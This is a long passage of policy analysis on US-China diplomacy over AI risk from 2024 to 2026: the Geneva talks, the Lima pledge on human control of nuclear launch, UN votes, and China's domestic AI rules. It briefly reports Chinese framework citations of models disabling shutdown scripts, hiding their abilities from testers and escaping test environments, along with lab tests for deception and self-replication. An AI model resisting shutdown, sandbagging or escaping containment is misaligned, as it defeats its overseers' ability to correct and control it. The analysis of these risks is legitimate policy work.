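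The harsher version, that the Chinese delegation refused to discuss risk, is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The talks lasted seven hours, and both governments reported an exchange of views on risk. Four of the six Chinese bodies regulate, fund or plan AI, so the delegation was not purely political, though neither government published the names or ranks of the people it sent. It is more likely that the Chinese officials discussed risks but had little interest in them and much more in chips. That would fit both official accounts and what the four attendees remembered.

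Even the milder claim, that Beijing showed low urgency, comes mostly from the American side. The Los Angeles Times does not identify its four sources, but the disappointment they describe is American, and the newspaper quotes no Chinese official. It is also unclear what the Americans had hoped for, since they proposed no limit for the Chinese delegation to turn down. The delegation could disappoint them only by showing little interest in the subject.

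Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives two explanations for the Chinese attitude. The first is distrust. He told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally regards any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". The second is that the Chinese were in less of a hurry. Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang Yi sincerely accepted in principle that the two countries had to cooperate, and authorised the talks for that reason, but saw them as part of a long process. He describes the Chinese as less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Warnings about a system escaping its makers therefore seemed abstract to them, and remote from the uses of AI spreading through their economy.

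Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was either uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He points out that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely and sometimes speak frankly about it. The heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained of a shortage of computing power, and some have said they may never catch up with the Americans. He thinks China fell behind because it lacked the means to keep up, not because it had chosen a different goal. He also warns of a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by pleading that it is behind. The newspaper's examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, both of which produced agreements that Washington came to regret.

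If Remler is right, the Chinese officials in Geneva may have called runaway AI theoretical because it suited them, while privately taking it more seriously. But most of his evidence comes from laboratories, and much of it from 2026. An engineer in Hangzhou can want to build AGI while the officials who approve his budget want better factory software. In the same article, Sheehan notes that Americans expect a race to AGI so readily that some suspect China's focus on applications hides a secret programme. He adds that Chinese firms are held back by a lack of money as well as chips, since the leading listed ones are worth about $20 billion and OpenAI about $800 billion. Chinese firms could therefore have been ambitious while the state put most of its effort elsewhere, and ministry officials would still have sounded much as they did in Geneva.

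### Who let the channel lapse

Neither government announced an end to the talks. In late August 2024, after Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing, China's foreign ministry said the two sides would hold a second round at a suitable time. That November, the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan calls this agreement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed the two governments could agree on something about AI. By then Donald Trump had won the American election, and the Biden administration had two months left.

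Sullivan says he told Trump's incoming advisers that they should pick up the dialogue, but found them far more laissez-faire about AI and not particularly interested. He has a reason to blame his successors, but other evidence supports his account. The new vice-president argued against regulation in Paris in February 2025. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. These policymakers thought the winner of the race would take everything, so America had to speed up.

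From January 2025, then, Washington let the channel lapse. For the eight months before that, the evidence does not clearly show which government was responsible for the lack of a second meeting. The first had taken six months to arrange, so slow diplomacy might be the only reason there was no second before the American election. Beijing does not seem to have pressed hard for one, which fits what Sullivan says about its urgency, but it did not refuse one either, because nobody had invited it.

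### How to tell refusal from low urgency

The refusal reading is that the Chinese officials had no intention of discussing limits on AI, and raised chips to change the subject or to demand a concession they knew Washington would not make. The low-urgency reading is that they did not yet believe runaway AI was a near danger, and spent the day on a grievance that was costing their country money. Both readings fit what happened at the talks, and they differ only in what they imply would happen afterwards.

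An alarming new AI system should make Beijing more willing to talk if it merely felt little urgency, but should make little difference if it had already decided to refuse. American chip controls provide another test. China broke off climate talks with the United States in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and American diplomats cite the episode as a reason to expect little from AI talks. If Beijing also treats AI talks as a favour it can withdraw, it should stay away while the controls last and leave when Washington tightens them. If it has come to fear AI itself, it should protest against the controls but keep attending. The best test would be a specific American offer of a mutual limit, which no administration has made.

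Sullivan's remark about a trap points to a distrust that would not disappear as the danger grew. A frightened Chinese government might quickly agree to talks and still think that any limit Washington proposed was designed to keep China weak. Rising urgency would then explain why it attended but would not reliably predict what it would sign. The selective view also predicts that China would return whenever it could get a hearing on chips.

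### Busan, Mythos and the Beijing summit

Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025 at an airport in Busan, South Korea. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on their deal is about trade. China agreed to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, drop its rare earth export controls, and end its retaliation against American chipmakers. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry listed AI among several areas where cooperation looked promising, alongside telecoms fraud and infectious disease. Listing a subject commits China to nothing, so the mention shows only that Xi's diplomats still wanted AI on the agenda when Washington did not. The two governments held no AI talks for nearly eleven months afterward.

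The American position changed because of Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which Anthropic gave a limited release in spring 2026. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uncovered flaws that experts had missed for decades, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), which also predicted that Chinese models would soon have similar abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was alarmed after meeting the heads of America's largest banks and privately recommended that the government review new models before release. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the White House assured companies that any review would be voluntary.

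Before Trump flew to Beijing in May, American and Chinese officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior American official said its form was "yet to be determined". *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) made a similarly modest proposal for a dialogue to build a common understanding of the technology, leaving specific outcomes for later. Even within Anthropic, which has championed diplomacy, some people worried that Beijing would use its weaker position to entangle American companies just as they were about to succeed.

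The Trump-Xi summit produced little on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to come to Washington in the autumn. The two presidents discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), and by September the advanced chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being delivered.

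Sullivan thinks that Beijing's urgency and its stake in the matter had both risen by May. That rise is what one would expect if Beijing had felt little urgency in Geneva, and it is the best single piece of evidence for the low-urgency reading. But the Americans in Geneva had warned about an AI that escapes its makers, whereas Mythos worked as its makers intended and was in American hands. Chinese officials might have feared AI itself, or only America with a better weapon. Remler reports that some Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", which sounds more like the second fear. A government with that fear would want to constrain the Americans but might still see no reason to slow its own laboratories.

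For more than a year, Washington showed no interest in talks and regarded the subject as an obstacle to winning. It changed its mind only when a model alarmed American bankers. Before then, a Chinese analyst would have had the same difficulty telling refusal from low urgency that Americans have had with Geneva. The American reluctance turned out to be mostly low urgency, at least about attending talks.

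### The dialogue of September 2026

By the autumn, the Americans were the ones seeking dialogue. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Beijing had accepted the talks but remained suspicious. Shortly before they resumed, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, Thorbecke reported. Sullivan had described the same fear in May, and a month of state visits was unlikely to remove it.

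Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The visit produced the first AI commitments that both governments had published since the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in 2024. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side, and the wording nearly matches. In both, the governments establish a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and agree to set up a channel between them for AI incidents. The Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about the White House's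 unconfirmed reports of more important agreements.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also lists tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and crisis communication between the two armed forces, but no relief from chip controls. So by 2026 Beijing had accepted a dialogue on AI risks without the relief that, on the harshest account of Geneva, it had demanded in 2024 before it would discuss safety at all.

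This is only weak evidence against the strong form of the refusal reading, because a dialogue is the first of the five levels of commitment, and a government that had no intention of accepting limits could agree to one. The setting also fits the selective view, because the talks came under the trade consultations, where China also argues about tariffs and technology. Thorbecke had urged both governments to keep the AI talks apart from the economic contest so that neither could use existential risks as a bargaining tool. The two governments combined them instead, and the choice was as much American as Chinese, since Bessent led for Washington on both subjects.

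Neither government offered anything that would slow its own developers. Just before the visit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) had written in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down, though the two had plenty to talk about. The American position was also inconsistent. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials were discussing guardrails with China while Trump rejected them in public. A Chinese negotiator would have had good reason to wonder whether an agreement with Bessent would bind the president.

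### Shenzhen

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas datacentres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi held their next meeting three days later in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Beijing kept AI in the conversation even though the restrictions gave it an excuse to drop the subject, as it had dropped climate change in 2022.

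Xi's remark is easier to explain if Beijing wanted AI talks for reasons beyond chips. But Xinhua reports it as Xi's own appeal, not something the presidents agreed, and does not mention the September dialogue or the incident channel. The controls were also in dispute, and the two sides left Shenzhen without resolving their quarrel over AI chips, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

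The Americans reported more. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). At the same summit he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

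That would be a significant pledge if both governments confirmed it. But Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and a week later neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The phrase in the Chinese account, keeping AI under human control, is so broad that it could mean what Bessent described or nothing specific. Bessent may have reported a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to write down, or he may have mistaken a general remark for agreement.

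| Meeting | Agreed in writing on AI | Reported by one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | China's protest over export controls; America's complaint about misuse |
| Busan, October 2025 | Nothing | China: AI is a promising area for cooperation |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing signed | America, before the summit: a wish for a communication channel |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | America: both sides will say "super intelligence" |
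| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No joint text | America: joint guardrails, and humans in major military decisions. China: Xi's call for closer coordination on safety |

The best chip that China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model. Bessent also said that Chinese customers had ordered very few because they were trying to build their own supply. He was defending his government's policy and may have had the reason wrong. But if Chinese buyers were passing up chips that Washington would let them buy, a little more access would be a weak reward for attending safety talks. Beijing might still want the best chips, the machines that make them, or an end to a policy it finds humiliating. A negotiator who offered it H200s in return for a safety commitment would probably get neither a deal nor a clear refusal.

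The low-urgency reading has so far predicted Beijing's attendance better than the refusal reading. Xi's officials returned to AI risk after Mythos without any relief from export controls, and Xi raised it again after Washington had tightened them. It was still unclear in early December whether they had also held the exchange promised for November, and a quiet cancellation after the new chip rule would support the refusal reading. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

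Outsiders could learn more from the incident channel than from another round of talks, depending on details that the governments have not published. Berkowitz notes that neither has explained what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each would have to tell the other. Either side might also decline to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing would give up nothing by receiving a warning about an American model. Calling Washington to report that a Chinese model had escaped control would mean admitting a failure to a rival, so a government that did so would be giving credible evidence that it took the danger seriously.

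## The statement on human control of nuclear launch and China's record on military AI

Before September 2026, Washington and Beijing had made only one specific written pledge about AI. Biden and Xi agreed on the one-sentence pledge in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Trump took office. In the version published by the White House, both men affirmed that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI, just before a line on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

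The first Chinese account of the meeting, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), also contains the nuclear sentence. Its wording is identical to the American text, except that the presidents "stressed" the point rather than "affirmed" it. The account leaves out the American lines on addressing the risks of AI, making it safer and developing military AI prudently. About three and a half hours later, a spokesperson included all of them in the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Beijing is unlikely to have omitted the lines to avoid a commitment, since they were vaguer than the nuclear sentence and committed it to less. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Han and Yang attach the nuclear clause to a sentence about governing AI, so Chinese readers could see the connection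 between the two as easily as American ones.

### Two years of requests

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2023 Washington put the same wording into the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles for other governments to endorse, but it dropped the nuclear passage from the final version that November. Newspapers predicted that Biden and Xi would announce a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons at Woodside the same month, but the presidents agreed only that their experts should meet.

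On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, made the request publicly, saying that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to The Edge Malaysia. He suggested that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council might make one together. The Geneva talks twelve days later produced no statement. Tong Zhao thought at the time that the subject did not appeal to China's leaders.

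heise online's *USA and China* reports that in July China cancelled a meeting of the US-China working group on nuclear arms control in protest at an American arms sale to Taiwan, and that Beijing had long opposed the human-control agreement. In September, China attended a summit on military AI in Seoul, a different event from the AI Seoul Summit of that May. About 60 governments, but not China, endorsed its final document, the Blueprint for Action, which repeated the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi accepted the shorter sentence in Lima. China had never made such a statement before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

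A reporter asked Sullivan that day whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese and said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one. When another reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries could not agree on "basically anything" in either field.

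By his own account, the pledge did not stop anything either side was about to do. He presented it as a basic principle to build on, but he would not predict a next step and had no assurance that the Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

### What the sentence covers

The decision to use nuclear weapons comes late in a long process. Satellites and radars detect something, analysts and computers judge what it is, and staff officers prepare options. A leader then chooses, and crews carry out the order. The Lima sentence applies to the leader's choice.

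The stages before a launch decision can matter as much as the decision itself. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, correctly decided that the alarm was false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A government could replace an officer in Petrov's role with an AI system and still keep the Lima pledge, as long as a person made the final choice based on its reports.

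The person deciding whether to launch might not have long to think. A missile fired from the United States takes about half an hour to reach China, and one from a submarine in the western Pacific takes less. A leader might have ten minutes, a screen that rates an attack as nearly certain, and a recommended response. He would be in control in the sense that nothing would happen unless he ordered it, but he would have almost no way to check what he was told. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly raised this problem in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. Its members worried about shorter response times, false or misleading outputs, and automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement.

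| | Lima sentence, 2024 | American, British and French wording, 2022 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's decision to launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warnings and advice that inform the decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying out the order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing a doctrine on human control | No | No | Urged |
| AI in conventional targeting | No | No | No |
| Verification | No | No | No |

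The statement's omission of conventional targeting is a larger gap than it looks. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In a war over Taiwan, an American AI targeting system that identified DF-26 launchers as conventional threats might destroy part of China's nuclear force without anyone deciding to. Chinese commanders would then have to judge whether the attack on their nuclear force was deliberate. The AI would have helped create the crisis even if a person still decided whether to launch.

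Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the pledge. An inspector would have to examine software in the most secret part of the armed forces, and even with a complete copy could not tell whether officers in a crisis would question its advice. Nobody has defined "human control" either. Switzerland voted for the UN resolution but complained that it ignored the specific issues involved in ensuring human control of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). India abstained, partly because countries understand the concepts differently.

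The Lima statement only just reaches the third level of the five-level scale, a specific mutual pledge. Both leaders made it and its content is definite, but they affirmed the need for human control without explicitly promising what their own forces would do. The 1998 agreement on targeting was worded slightly more firmly.

### Summits, declarations and votes

China's other choices on military AI were whether to endorse summit documents and how to vote on UN resolutions. UN vote counts are listed as for, against and abstaining.

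| Text | Support | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 governments | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American political declaration, final version November 2023 | More than 50 by late 2024 | Did not endorse | Led |
| Autonomous weapons, UN committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Abstained | For |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 governments | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
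| Autonomous weapons, UN, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, UN, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, UN, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Against |
| Exchanges on military AI, UN, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 governments attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

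The three summits belong to one series, on responsible AI in the military domain. The Hague document was a general appeal to use military AI responsibly. It committed China to nothing specific and had no passage on nuclear command. The Blueprint was more detailed, including on nuclear weapons, and China did not endorse it. Beijing had done the same with civilian AI, signing the general text at Bletchley but not the more specific one at the AI Seoul Summit, a few months before the Blueprint.

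China has abstained every year in UN votes on autonomous weapons, including the 2023 committee vote (United Nations, *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023). In 2024 it abstained alongside Israel, India, Ukraine, Poland and others, several of them at war or bordering a country at war (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked countries to finish drafting elements of a possible agreement on these weapons, with a view to negotiations.

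China's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon helps to explain why it holds back. In a 2018 paper to the UN talks on these weapons in Geneva, it said that such a weapon must be lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. China has been willing for years to support a ban, provided that it decides which weapons the ban covers. A ban on weapons that meet all five conditions would affect almost no real programme, because hardly any army would buy a weapon it could not switch off. In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones along much the same lines. It also prefers to keep the subject in the Geneva talks, where any member can block a decision.

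The vote on nuclear command looks like a better test of the Lima pledge, because the Assembly cited the pledge with approval and urged other countries to make similar ones. The Assembly also went much further than the pledge, demanding human control and oversight of the whole system for commanding nuclear forces. It urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines affirming this and to tell international forums how they apply them. China abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

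China's abstention is weak evidence that it plans to automate its nuclear forces, because none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Nuclear powers dislike other countries telling them how to run their arsenals, whatever they intend to do with AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists nine votes against, including those of the United States, Britain and France, which had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans involved at every critical stage. India also abstained, though it stated that humans would make its decisions on nuclear use. It thought that AI might improve command systems and did not want to stigmatise the technology.

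China's position barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while Washington's changed sharply. The United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025. It also opposed the resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange informal exchanges in Geneva. It argued that the text risked going down "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China was not among the ten countries that opposed that resolution or abstained, so it almost certainly voted in favour. Beijing therefore took a milder line than Washington on all three resolutions of December 2025. Abstaining is also an easy way to avoid annoying the many developing countries that voted yes.

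### Whether the pledge cost Beijing anything

The military case that Xi gave up nothing in Lima is strong. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. That posture suits a country that plans to absorb an attack and retaliate later, and such a country doesn't need a machine that can launch within minutes. The Communist Party also guards its command of the armed forces more closely than almost any other power it holds, so it would be very unlikely to let software decide on nuclear war.

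The sceptic can add that the Lima pledge does not restrict AI for interpreting sensor data, a use that China might actually want. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards a posture in which it could launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, and is building the silos, radars and satellites to do so. A country with that posture has to interpret sensor data very quickly, which makes AI attractive.

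The pledge was also safe for Beijing because Biden had two months left in office and could not follow up with a harder request. Washington gave up nothing either, since it had made a broader commitment two years earlier.

The opposing argument is that Beijing would not have delayed if the statement had required no concession. China could have made it at Woodside, or when Dean asked in May 2024, but held out for reasons that had little to do with human control of launch. China has about 600 warheads to America's 3,700 or so, and the weaker nuclear power gains more from keeping its opponent uncertain, so Chinese leaders have long avoided discussing their forces with Washington at all. Making the statement also meant accepting a principle that the United States had been promoting as the mark of a responsible nuclear power. These concessions were small, but they explain the delay better than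 the idea that Beijing gave up nothing.

Beijing could also have been withholding a concession that had no value to it until it got something in return. If so, it is hard to see what it got. Xi criticised American export controls in his opening remarks in Lima, and Biden defended them. Sixteen days after the meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls again, and Beijing did not withdraw the pledge. At most, Xi received goodwill and a reputation for responsibility at the start of a difficult transition. The selective view allows for that kind of motive, but it has more trouble explaining the lack of any relief on chips.

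Supporters of talks also point out that the first specific mutual pledge on AI came six months after the Geneva meeting, which had disappointed the Americans. Both governments mention their "candid and constructive" AI dialogue in the same paragraph as the pledge. But neither has said that the Geneva talks led to the pledge, and American officials were already pursuing it beforehand, so the talks may have contributed little. Still, the pledge shows that Beijing remained open to the subject after a fruitless first meeting.

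The pledge is harder to defend as the first step Sullivan hoped for. In the two years that followed, the governments made no second written pledge on military AI. The nearest thing is Bessent's unconfirmed report of an understanding on military decisions in Shenzhen. So McGuire's prediction that the nuclear pledge would have no successor has held so far, though Washington let the talks lapse in 2025 and is at least as responsible as Beijing.

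The Lima statement is good evidence that Xi will abandon a diplomatic habit to endorse a shared principle, even during a dispute with Washington over chips. It is poor evidence of whether he would accept limits on frontier AI, because the pledge rules out only something China did not want to do, while a cap on training would slow work it does want to do. Asking China to extend the pledge to early warning would be a better test, since it is still building its early-warning system and may want the option of using AI in it. Beijing did not endorse wording that broad in Seoul in 2024 or at the United Nations in 2025. Both times the wording was part of a longer text that China could have objected to for other reasons, so neither case shows how Xi would respond if an American president asked him only about early warning.

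## Whether Beijing limits its own AI developers

How Beijing treats its own AI companies shows better than the Lima pledge what it would lose by accepting a limit on frontier AI. A government that already restricts its firms gives up less by promising to restrict them. Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 without a treaty, so when the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 it had almost nothing left to shut down. If Beijing already stopped its companies from building dangerous models, it would give up little more by promising Washington the same.

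Domestic rules make an international commitment easier for Beijing to accept only if both cover the same activity. Requiring chatbots to avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square, for example, does not make a cap on training easier to accept. The effect of Beijing's rules therefore depends on which dangers they address, as well as how strict they are.

### What the binding rules cover

China's main rules on AI models are the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion, it must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Companies must also uphold "core socialist values". Wang (2026) concludes in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* that ideological control and regime security are central to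 what Beijing means by "AI safety".

Before registering, companies test their models under technical requirements from February 2024. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of its model's answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable medical advice. None of the 31 deals specifically with helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network, or with an AI that evades its operators.

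Registration also comes too late to catch some frontier dangers. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could train a system that can attack power grids or deceive its makers, use it internally for months without registering it, and begin to lose control of it in that time.

Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Enforcement intensified in 2026, and much of it concerned labelling, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, lists Jianying and Jimeng AI, two ByteDance apps for making videos and images, among the products the regulator punished. Labels help people spot fakes, but they don't limit how powerful a model can be.

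Some newer rules cover more than content. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects in advance, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). These reviews affect research before release, but each committee belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews. In May the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. That phrase could cover an agent that deletes a customer's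 files as well as one that escapes its developers' control.

Beijing can restrain its AI companies. It blocked Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus and barred Manus executives from leaving the country while it investigated the deal, according to Wang. But there is no public case of Beijing holding back a Chinese model because it was too capable. Washington has done so at least once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). California also has a law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and fines them up to $1 million per violation. So China regulates what models can output more strictly than America does, but it is doubtful that the same is true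 of frontier dangers.

### Frontier dangers in the voluntary texts

Chinese officials write about loss of control mainly in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has issued every September since 2024 under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. In the 2024 version, the committee would not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 revision, it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles, according to The Straits Times. It also introduced five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

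By 2026 TC260 was describing some of these dangers as present. The committee writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology moves faster than they can predict or control. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems, dangers that also worry American laboratories.

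Yet in the same document the committee calls promoting innovation the "first priority", and it lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks because they threaten the supply of chips and software. China's main technical text on AI safety therefore includes a complaint about chips, as Beijing's diplomacy did. A Chinese law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark. It could also preview binding standards and perhaps regulations, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested about the previous version. Some binding rules are plausible, since TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and scholars have drafted AI laws. But three editions of the framework have appeared without a binding limit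 on what a model may be able to do.

Officials who enforce rules seem to care less about loss of control than those who draft frameworks do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese regulators as still focused on politically sensitive content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely soon. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that he began with hostile forces using fabricated video to stir up unrest, and that his remedies included stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

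Xi spoke of loss of control at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, apparently the first time he had publicly described it as a danger specific to AI. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* doubt that he meant what Western researchers mean, a system whose goals differ from its makers'. One difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a speech about AI *anquan* may refer to a runaway model, a cyberattack or a threat to the Party. American negotiators would be wise to ask their Chinese counterparts for examples of what they mean by "human control".

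Companies have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a state-backed body. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, be open about what their models can do, and study frontier risks. Singer saw a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political aims tightly constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do. Both points may be correct, since a company can test its models for biological knowledge as well as political errors. The greater weakness is that signatories face no penalty for doing nothing. When the companies renewed the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, DeepSeek was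 missing, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

The most specific Chinese text is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. Under the framework, a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one that crosses a red line must have its development or deployment suspended. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models for dangers including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for their ability to persuade people, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

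At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, China did not join the ministers who planned to identify such thresholds. Fourteen months later, Chinese scientists had written some, so lack of expertise would be a poor excuse for avoiding the subject in talks. But their laboratory cannot impose them on Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the government has not imposed them.

The China AI Safety and Development Association has even less power over companies. It began in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit, with a text calling for international cooperation to prevent substantial AI risks. That July it hosted the first main-stage session on safety at the Shanghai conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The association is useful as a contact for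 foreign scientists, but it would not enforce a limit.

### What the companies promised and what they did

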